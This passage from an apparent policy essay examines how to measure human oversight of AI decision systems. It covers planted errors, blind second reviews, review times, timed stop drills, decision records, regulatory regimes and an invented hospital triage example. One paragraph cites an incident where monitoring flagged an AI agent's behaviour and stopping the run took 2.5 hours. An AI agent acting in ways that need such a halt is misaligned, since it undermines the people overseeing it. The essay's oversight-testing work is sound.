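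Suppose the bank in the example of 1,000 rankings and 10 overrides doesn't know how many rankings were wrong. A second officer re-examines all 10 overrides and finds that 7 were justified. The officer also checks 200 of the 990 approved rankings and finds 8 errors, or 4%, which suggests about 40 missed errors in all 990. The estimated catch rate is 7 out of 47, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 8% to 26%.

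If these were the same officers who found 80% of the planted errors, something would be wrong with the seeded test. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on a system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently, which here is 85% divided by 20%, or more than 4. He takes a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the system share blind spots, such as accepting the same misleading payslip. But a high ratio could also mean that the planted errors were too easy to spot. The bank could check by planting copies of the model's past mistakes.

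Chen and colleagues' study of clinical AI shows how to organise a careful second review. Three clinicians independently scored each decision in a sample without knowing which system had made it, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. The clinicians knew each patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. Without that rule, a second reviewer at the bank might call an approval wrong just because the borrower later lost their job.

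An AI model could do the second review more cheaply, but Chen and colleagues found that their AI judge and the clinicians disagreed most about how much harm a decision could do. That is a serious weakness because potential harm determines which missed errors matter most. The second model may also miss the same errors as the first.

Some missed errors will surface without anyone looking for them, for instance when an applicant complains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether each defect was found during review, after review but before use, or after use. Defects in the last two groups are misses if a person had reviewed the output. But counting only these would make oversight look better than it is, because many rejected applicants never find out that the bank made a mistake.

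Second reviews can also show when a company may safely check less. Lijo calculates how many consecutive audited drafts must be error-free to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given level. The number is roughly 3 divided by that level. To show that fewer than 1% of rankings are wrong, the bank would need about 300 consecutive audits without an error.

### Review times and first judgements

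Most software already records how long a file was open. The bank should look at the whole distribution of these times, because an average can hide rushed reviews. If an officer spends ten seconds on half of the files and almost six minutes on the other half, the average is three minutes, which the bank considers a proper review.

Review times can reveal reviews that were too short to be proper, but they can't prove that longer ones were thorough. Lijo recommends considering review time alongside the errors reviewers miss. In his example, one analyst spends 34 minutes on a report and fixes two wrong figures, while another finishes in six minutes and leaves both in. On speed alone, the second analyst would look better. The bank can combine the two measures by calculating the catch rate on seeded files separately for reviews of under 30 seconds, 30 seconds to two minutes, and longer. If the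 rate is much lower for reviews of under 30 seconds, the bank has evidence for a minimum time. The comparison is fair only if the planted errors in each group are about equally hard to spot.

Recording the officer's judgement before they see the ranking can help explain why they missed an error. The officer may have lacked the skill to spot it, or may have been right at first and then switched to the model's answer, as some physicians in the CORA study did. If officers often switch this way, more training in credit analysis might not help much, because they already knew the right answer. To limit the extra work, the bank could collect first judgements on one in 20 files, chosen at random.

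Ghanem also suggests periodically having reviewers do some of the work without the machine and measuring their catch rate on seeded faults. If that rate falls from year to year, the reviewers may be losing the skill they need to check the machine.

### Timed stop drills

A working stop button is useless if nobody presses it in time. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the system's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it then took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A faster alarm would have made little difference, because almost all of the delay came after the review began.

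The bank can measure the same intervals in a drill. On a test copy of the loan system, a tester makes the model reject every applicant from one district without telling the staff on duty. Observers record when the alarm sounds, when an officer opens it, when somebody decides to stop the ranking, and when the last automatic decision goes out. They then check the safe state by counting the waiting applications to see whether all of them reached the staff who handle them by hand.

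The total time should be shorter than the time the fault would take to cause serious harm, which is also the idea behind the reaction timeframe in the draft European standard. If the model sends 40 rejections an hour and the drill takes 90 minutes, a real fault would produce 60 wrong letters. The bank could then decide whether it can recall 60 letters or needs a faster way to stop the model.

Some drills should take place when the usual staff are away, because Citigroup's monitoring team was on leave when its trader made the $444 billion error. Others should simulate a sudden rise in alarms. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags reaching a team that reviews about 50 a week. At that pace the backlog would take almost two years to clear, although people would presumably work faster in an emergency.

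### What a decision record should contain

Drills and seeded errors test how reviewers perform in general. If a rejected applicant complains, an outsider has to reconstruct one particular review, which the log entry "approved, 14:02, officer 7" doesn't allow. A more useful record would contain the following:

| Content | In the loan example | What an outsider can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | The ranking, the reasons given, any warnings and the model version | Whether the officer could have seen the problem |
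| When | The times when the officer opened the file and made the decision | Whether there was time for a review |
| To whom | The officer's name, training and authority, and the number of files waiting | Whether this person was able and free to disagree |
| What else the officer opened | The payslip and credit report, but not the letter from the employer | Whether the officer looked beyond the model |
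| What the officer decided | The first judgement, if the bank collected one, and the final decision | Whether the model changed the officer's mind |
| Why | A reason that refers to facts in the file | Whether the reason fits the evidence |
| What happened later | Any error that came to light, when, and how serious it was | Whether the review missed something |

Ghanem would add the machine's uncertainty and the sources of its evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would add how much AI helped with the review itself, which matters if an officer approved a ranking after reading only an AI-written summary of the file.

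Instead of storing a picture of every screen, the bank can keep the data and the version of the software that displayed them, and rebuild the screen when someone asks. It should protect these records from later changes, as drug factories do with their audit trails, and test whether they are complete. For example, it could give 20 records to someone from another department and ask what each officer saw and why they decided as they did. If that person can answer for only 12, the bank can use the other eight to find out what the software should have logged.

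Reasons are the weakest part of the record because an officer can write a plausible one after a careless decision. A reason is more convincing if it mentions something that appears only in a document the officer opened.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these measures depend on knowing which outputs were wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws planted in machine-learning experiments, first has human reviewers check the flaws. The reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one before they learn what the flaw is. They then rate the flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid. A bank could have two senior officers check its seeded files in the same way and leave out any they disagree on.

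Dropping the ambiguous cases makes the test fairer but also easier, because those are often the cases real reviewers struggle with. The bank could report them separately instead.

Disagreement affects second reviews even more. In the earlier example, the second officer reported 8 errors among 200 approved rankings. If that officer wrongly objects to just 2% of sound rankings, about half of those 8 rankings were actually sound. The estimate of missed errors then falls from 40 to about 20, and the catch rate rises from 15% to 26%. When real errors are rare, a few mistakes by the second reviewer can change the result a lot, so a third person should check every error the second one reports.

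Adding reviewers may not settle whether a system is fair. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two districts apply for loans, and 900 from one and 800 from the other would repay. A perfectly accurate model would judge every applicant by whether they would repay, but it would approve 90% of applicants from one district and 80% from the other. To make the rates equal, the bank would have to reject 100 people who would repay or approve 100 who wouldn't.

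An officer who overrides the model to make the approval rates equal is therefore correcting unfairness under one definition and making needless overrides under another. The bank has to choose a definition and write it down before it tests its officers. The test can show whether they apply that definition, but not whether the bank chose the right one.

### What scores do to the people being scored

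Reviewers and their employers will adapt to whatever the bank measures. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose hit rate on seeded images falls below a minimum, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Screeners can raise their hit rate by flagging more images, since false alarms don't lower it. If the bank set a minimum override rate, officers could meet it by changing a few rankings that make no difference to anyone.

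Managers can also influence the result by choosing easy errors. Aviation authorities reduce this risk by controlling the test material. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the fake threats approved for British screening equipment. No such library exists for loan files, but the bank could have its internal auditors choose the errors, or the software company could supply mistakes the model has made at other banks. The errors also have to change regularly. At the airport in Buser's study, hit rates rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images too often. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

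Scores for individuals need far more data than scores for a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that took 214 seeded images per screener in half a year, on average. In the last half-year, when most scores were high and close together, it took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. An airport that used such scores to choose people for retraining could have picked some who were only unlucky.

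The bank's 60 seeded errors come to six per officer. The full set is useful for assessing the department, but an officer who found four and one who found six may be equally good. Even if each officer reviewed 80 files a day and 2% were seeded, they would see only about 190 seeded files in half a year. That might be enough for a first indication of an officer's performance, but probably not for a decision about their pay.

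Measurement is also intrusive. A complete decision record shows which documents an officer opened, how long they spent on each and how often they changed their mind. A manager could use the same data to identify the slowest officers, which would bring back the pressure to agree with the model. The bank can reduce this risk by reporting catch rates and review times only for teams, deleting detailed timings once the complaints period ends, and letting line managers see individual records only when a particular decision is under investigation. Officers should know that the bank plants errors, as the screeners in Buser's study did, but not which files contain them.

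## What evidence regulators could require

EU airports must give extra training to screeners who miss too many planted threats. Banks and hospitals rarely have to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, and the evidence they do need varies widely by field.

| Regime | What people oversee | Who tests the oversight | When | Main record | Who has to prove the case | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
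| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system and its outputs | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | Before sale, then monitoring | Technical file and logs | The provider, unless it follows a harmonised standard | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| US medical devices | The device in a user's hands | The manufacturer, with representative users | Before sale | Usability report for some devices | The manufacturer | A redesign and new test, or a case that the benefits outweigh the risk |
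| EU medicines | Each batch and, under draft rules, the AI model | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Before each batch goes on sale | Signed batch record and audit trail | The manufacturer | The batch stays in the factory |
| EU trading | Algorithms and their orders | The firm's risk and audit staff | Before use and every year | Validation report and order records | The firm, in its yearly self-assessment | A halt in trading or a fine |
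| US bank models | The model | Validators who didn't build it | Before use and periodically | Validation report and issue log | Nobody formally, because this is guidance | Limits on the model, but no criticism merely for ignoring the guidance |
| GDPR | One decision | Nobody in particular | Usually after a complaint | Notes on how far people were involved | The organisation | The decision counts as automated and may be unlawful |
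| Colorado | One decision | Nobody in particular | After the decision | Evidence of an independent review | The employer | Duties to explain and review, then fines if violations continue |

In almost every row, the firm assesses its own oversight. The most demanding tests of people take place before a product goes on sale, when nobody has had time to get used to it. The laws on individual decisions require no test, so a weak reviewer may go unnoticed until someone complains.

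### What the regimes could borrow

The European oversight standard could adopt the user test for medical devices. A provider would run simulated sessions with people like the real overseers and plant an error in each session. Device regulators could also apply the test more widely, since in FDA's example, a device with a new algorithm but an unchanged screen needs no new user test.

Under a draft medicines rule, a company should monitor a human reviewer like any other manual process. Banks and employers could do the same, and also track the share of errors the reviewer catches.

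Regulators could borrow hard limits and yearly certificates from trading rules. Loan software could cap each officer at 20 decisions an hour, or pause the model when too many cases are waiting. A vague certificate like Knight Capital's is of little use. A better one would require an executive to sign for specific figures, such as how many planted errors the reviewers found and how long the last stop drill took, because an investigator can disprove a false figure much more easily than a vague assurance.

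Colorado has a rebuttable presumption that the tool influenced the decision. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as saying, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." The AI Act also has a presumption, but it favours providers that follow a harmonised standard. The EU could combine the two approaches by granting its presumption only under a standard that requires a test with real overseers.

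Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer that couldn't explain how a tool had influenced a decision would breach its duty to inform the person affected, so ignorance would not be a defence. According to the law firm Seyfarth, people could also obtain the scores and inferences about them in a usable form rather than in unexplained internal codes. An applicant could then notice that the bank had recorded the wrong income, even if its reviewers had missed the error.

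The draft also required the notice to describe any human reviewer's role, but in one of its sample notices, the only description a student gets is that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student can't tell whether the review took one second or 20 minutes. The notice would be more useful if it listed what the reviewer had read.

Regulators can use this evidence only if the company has kept it. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while the working group behind Colorado's new law proposed three years for compliance records, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Six months is short, given that Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna patient, won his appeal seven months after his blood test.

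### What recent proposals would have an auditor do

Gaube and colleagues designed their documentation template for auditors and regulators as well as companies. An auditor would describe the task, the system, its users and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, the auditor would then record what overseers monitor, how they assess a risk, how they decide whether to step in and what they can do. The underlying framework suggests five questions to ask along the way:

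- Do overseers receive the right information in time?
- Can they notice the important parts of it?
- Do they interpret it correctly?
- Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
- Is there an action that would work in the circumstances?

In the template's hiring example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100%. The transcripts get worse when the sound is poor, and worse still if the applicant's first language isn't English. A warning tool alerts the hiring manager to both problems, and the manager can ignore the score. However, the completed template sets no threshold for doing so and leaves the decision to the manager's training, duties and "own discretion". If the software got one word in five wrong and the manager used the score anyway, an auditor would have no rule to hold the manager to. So the auditor should ask for a number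 wherever the template allows a description.

The air traffic example would give an auditor more evidence. The system would log the wind estimates and route calculations behind each predicted flight path, and staff could replay an incident. A bank examiner could use a similar replay to show an old loan application to a different officer.

The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues sorts an auditor's checks by type and by what they examine: data, models, processes or the final product. Three of its seven checks on human oversight concern users' choices, such as consent and opting out. These are worth having but irrelevant to whether an overseer catches errors. For the other four, the auditor confirms that an operator can take control at any time, that operators can supervise and intervene, that the organisation has documented its oversight, and that it keeps tamper-evident logs. An organisation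 might pass all four with a good demonstration and documentation.

Regulators could go further by adapting one of the same paper's robustness checks, chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system in a realistic environment to see whether the rest keeps working. An auditor could test the overseers in the same way. On a test copy of the loan software, the auditor would cut off the feed that supplies applicants' incomes and see whether anyone noticed the change in the rankings. This scenario is realistic, since a broken data feed helped mislead Citigroup's trader.

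A regulator could also build an audit method from material it has already published. AESIA's guide gives the forced-error mode to the deployer, but an inspector could choose the errors, ask the deployer to switch the mode on, and watch the staff work. In Colorado, an investigator could pick 20 rejected applicants and ask the employer for the kinds of evidence in the rules. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law also said developers should supply instructions for monitoring a tool and for finding the main factors behind a particular output. The investigator could follow those instructions on one real case. If they don't lead to an explanation, the employer's reviewers probably can't explain the output either.

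### An evidence file for a hospital triage model

The hospital, results and costs in the following example file are invented. The emergency department sees 60,000 patients a year. A model proposes an urgency level for each patient, and one of 30 triage nurses confirms or changes it. The model proposes too low a level for 2% of patients, or 1,200 a year, and some of them could wait for hours with a condition that needs treatment within minutes.

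The costs are based on assumed rates of €40 an hour for a nurse, €50 for an administrator or analyst and €100 for a senior doctor, and €1,200 a day for an outside tester.

| Tier and item | What it proves | Cost | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents: overseers' names, powers and thresholds | Somebody has the duty and, on paper, the right to overrule the model | €1,000 a year | Copy the provider's template and fill in names |
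| 1. Documents: training and assessment results | Nurses knew the model's limits on the day of the assessment | €2,400 a year | Share the answers |
| 2. Logs: a decision record for each patient | What the nurse saw and did, and when | €20,000 once, for software | Open every screen and wait before clicking |
| 2. Logs: monthly analysis by shift | Where reviews are unusually fast or changes rare | €2,400 a year | Report averages that hide the worst shift |
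| 3. Measured performance: planted errors in simulated sessions | How many errors nurses catch, and how often they change a correct level | €5,200 a year | Choose easy errors |
| 3. Measured performance: blind second review of 400 real cases | How often nurses miss errors in real work | €4,000 a year | Let the second reviewer see the first answer |
| 4. Independent test: an outsider chooses the cases, date and staff | Whether the hospital's own results hold up | €10,800 a year | Hire a tester who hopes for repeat business |
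| 4. Independent test: unannounced stop drill | How quickly the department can work without the model | €3,000 a year | Get a tip-off and put extra nurses on the shift |

An inspector who read only the documents would find nothing wrong with this hospital. Other organisations might fail even this tier. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of the job, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

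The logs also look reassuring. They show that nurses spend about 70 seconds on each patient and change 3% of the levels, with little difference between day and night.

The hospital then runs simulated sessions rather than planting errors in live work, because a fake patient would take up a nurse's time while real ones waited. Each nurse assesses 20 cases, four of which have been assigned too low a level. The 15 day nurses catch 54 of 60 errors, or 90%, but the 15 night nurses catch only 36 of 60, or 60%. The logs couldn't show this difference because the night nurses changed as many levels as the day nurses, but often the wrong ones. If a third of the model's 1,200 errors happen at night, and real work resembles the sessions, nurses miss about 160 errors at night and 80 during the day.

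The outside tester brings cases that the model got wrong at other hospitals. The nurses catch 66 of these 120 errors (55%), compared with 75% in the hospital's own test. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the hospital probably made its test too easy. In the stop drill, the department takes 50 minutes to return to manual triage. About six patients would normally arrive in that time, and the drill shows whether anybody assessed them.

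Not every system needs all four tiers. For a tool that schedules routine follow-up calls, a regulator could require nothing beyond the logs. For a triage model, it could presume that oversight is ineffective until the hospital produces results from the third tier. It could apply the fourth tier only to one hospital in ten, chosen at random each year, so that the others have a reason to run their own tests honestly.

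### Objections to mandatory tests

Businesses object first to the cost. In October 2026, Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost companies, and asked for one to help set the deadlines and the scope of the duties. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposal's publication. That gives a small firm very little time to notice the proposal and respond.

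The complaint is reasonable, and small firms have the most reason to worry. After the first year, the triage file costs €28,800 annually, or 48 cents per patient. A department with the same bill but only 6,000 patients would pay €4.80 per patient. Shared test cases would help, since most of the work of preparing them doesn't depend on the number of nurses. Random selection for the outside test would also help. But a patient whose symptoms the nurse underestimates suffers just as much in a small hospital, so the regulator should look for cheaper tests before it grants exemptions.

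Some deployers handle too few cases to measure a catch rate. A landlord who uses a screening tool for 12 applications a year would need decades of results to estimate one. The provider could test the tool with a group of landlords instead, and the regulator could require a second person to check every refusal.

Another objection is that results don't transfer between workplaces, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal for testing. The interview software from the hiring example could do well at a company where nearly all applicants grew up speaking English and badly at one where many didn't. A hospital with more doctors on duty at night may get better results from the same triage model.

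This is a good argument against relying on one national test, but it also makes local tests more important. Local tests can be short if the provider has already run a larger one. If overseers caught 80% of errors in the provider's test, a hospital could plant 20 errors and check whether its nurses do much worse. Catching ten or fewer would be a clear warning, because nurses with a true catch rate of 80% would do that badly only about once in 400 tests. Catching 14 would be weak evidence of a problem, because the same nurses would catch 14 or fewer about one time in five.

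Staff may object that this measurement is surveillance, and logging every click comes close. A planted-error session is less intrusive because it lasts only an hour and uses invented or anonymised cases. A regulator worried about surveillance could therefore require more testing and less continuous logging. It can't drop the decision record, since a harmed patient needs to know what the nurse saw, but it could forbid employers to use these records for pay or discipline unless someone has deliberately falsified them. Patients' privacy matters too, because a second reviewer reads their medical records, so the hospital should remove names where it can.

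The objection about false precision is harder to dismiss, because a catch rate is less exact than it looks. If the nurses catch 75% of 120 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 82%, and the result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. If a regulator set a minimum of 75% and required the whole interval to lie above it, the nurses would have to catch at least 100 of the 120.

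A regulator could use a low score as a trigger for investigation rather than use the number as a pass mark. A difference between 90% by day and 60% by night is useful even if neither figure is exact, because the hospital then knows to look at what happens at night. Replacing the number with a word such as "adequate" would make the assessment less precise but no more accurate.

Finally, some critics would rather improve the model or ban its use than test the people who review it, and for some tasks they are right. The draft medicines annex excludes generative AI from critical uses instead of relying on a reviewer to catch its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues note that scholars also question whether human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch can't settle that question.

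In other cases, the test results help decide between these options. The triage nurses miss 240 of the model's errors a year, affecting 0.4% of all patients. A better model that set the level too low for fewer than 0.4% of patients would make fewer of these errors without review than the present model does with it. The hospital should also test the nurses without the model. If they set the level too low for fewer than 0.4% of patients, the hospital would need another reason to keep the model, such as shorter queues. If the night nurses still missed 40% of errors after the hospital had changed their staffing and training, the regulator could restrict the model to the day shift.
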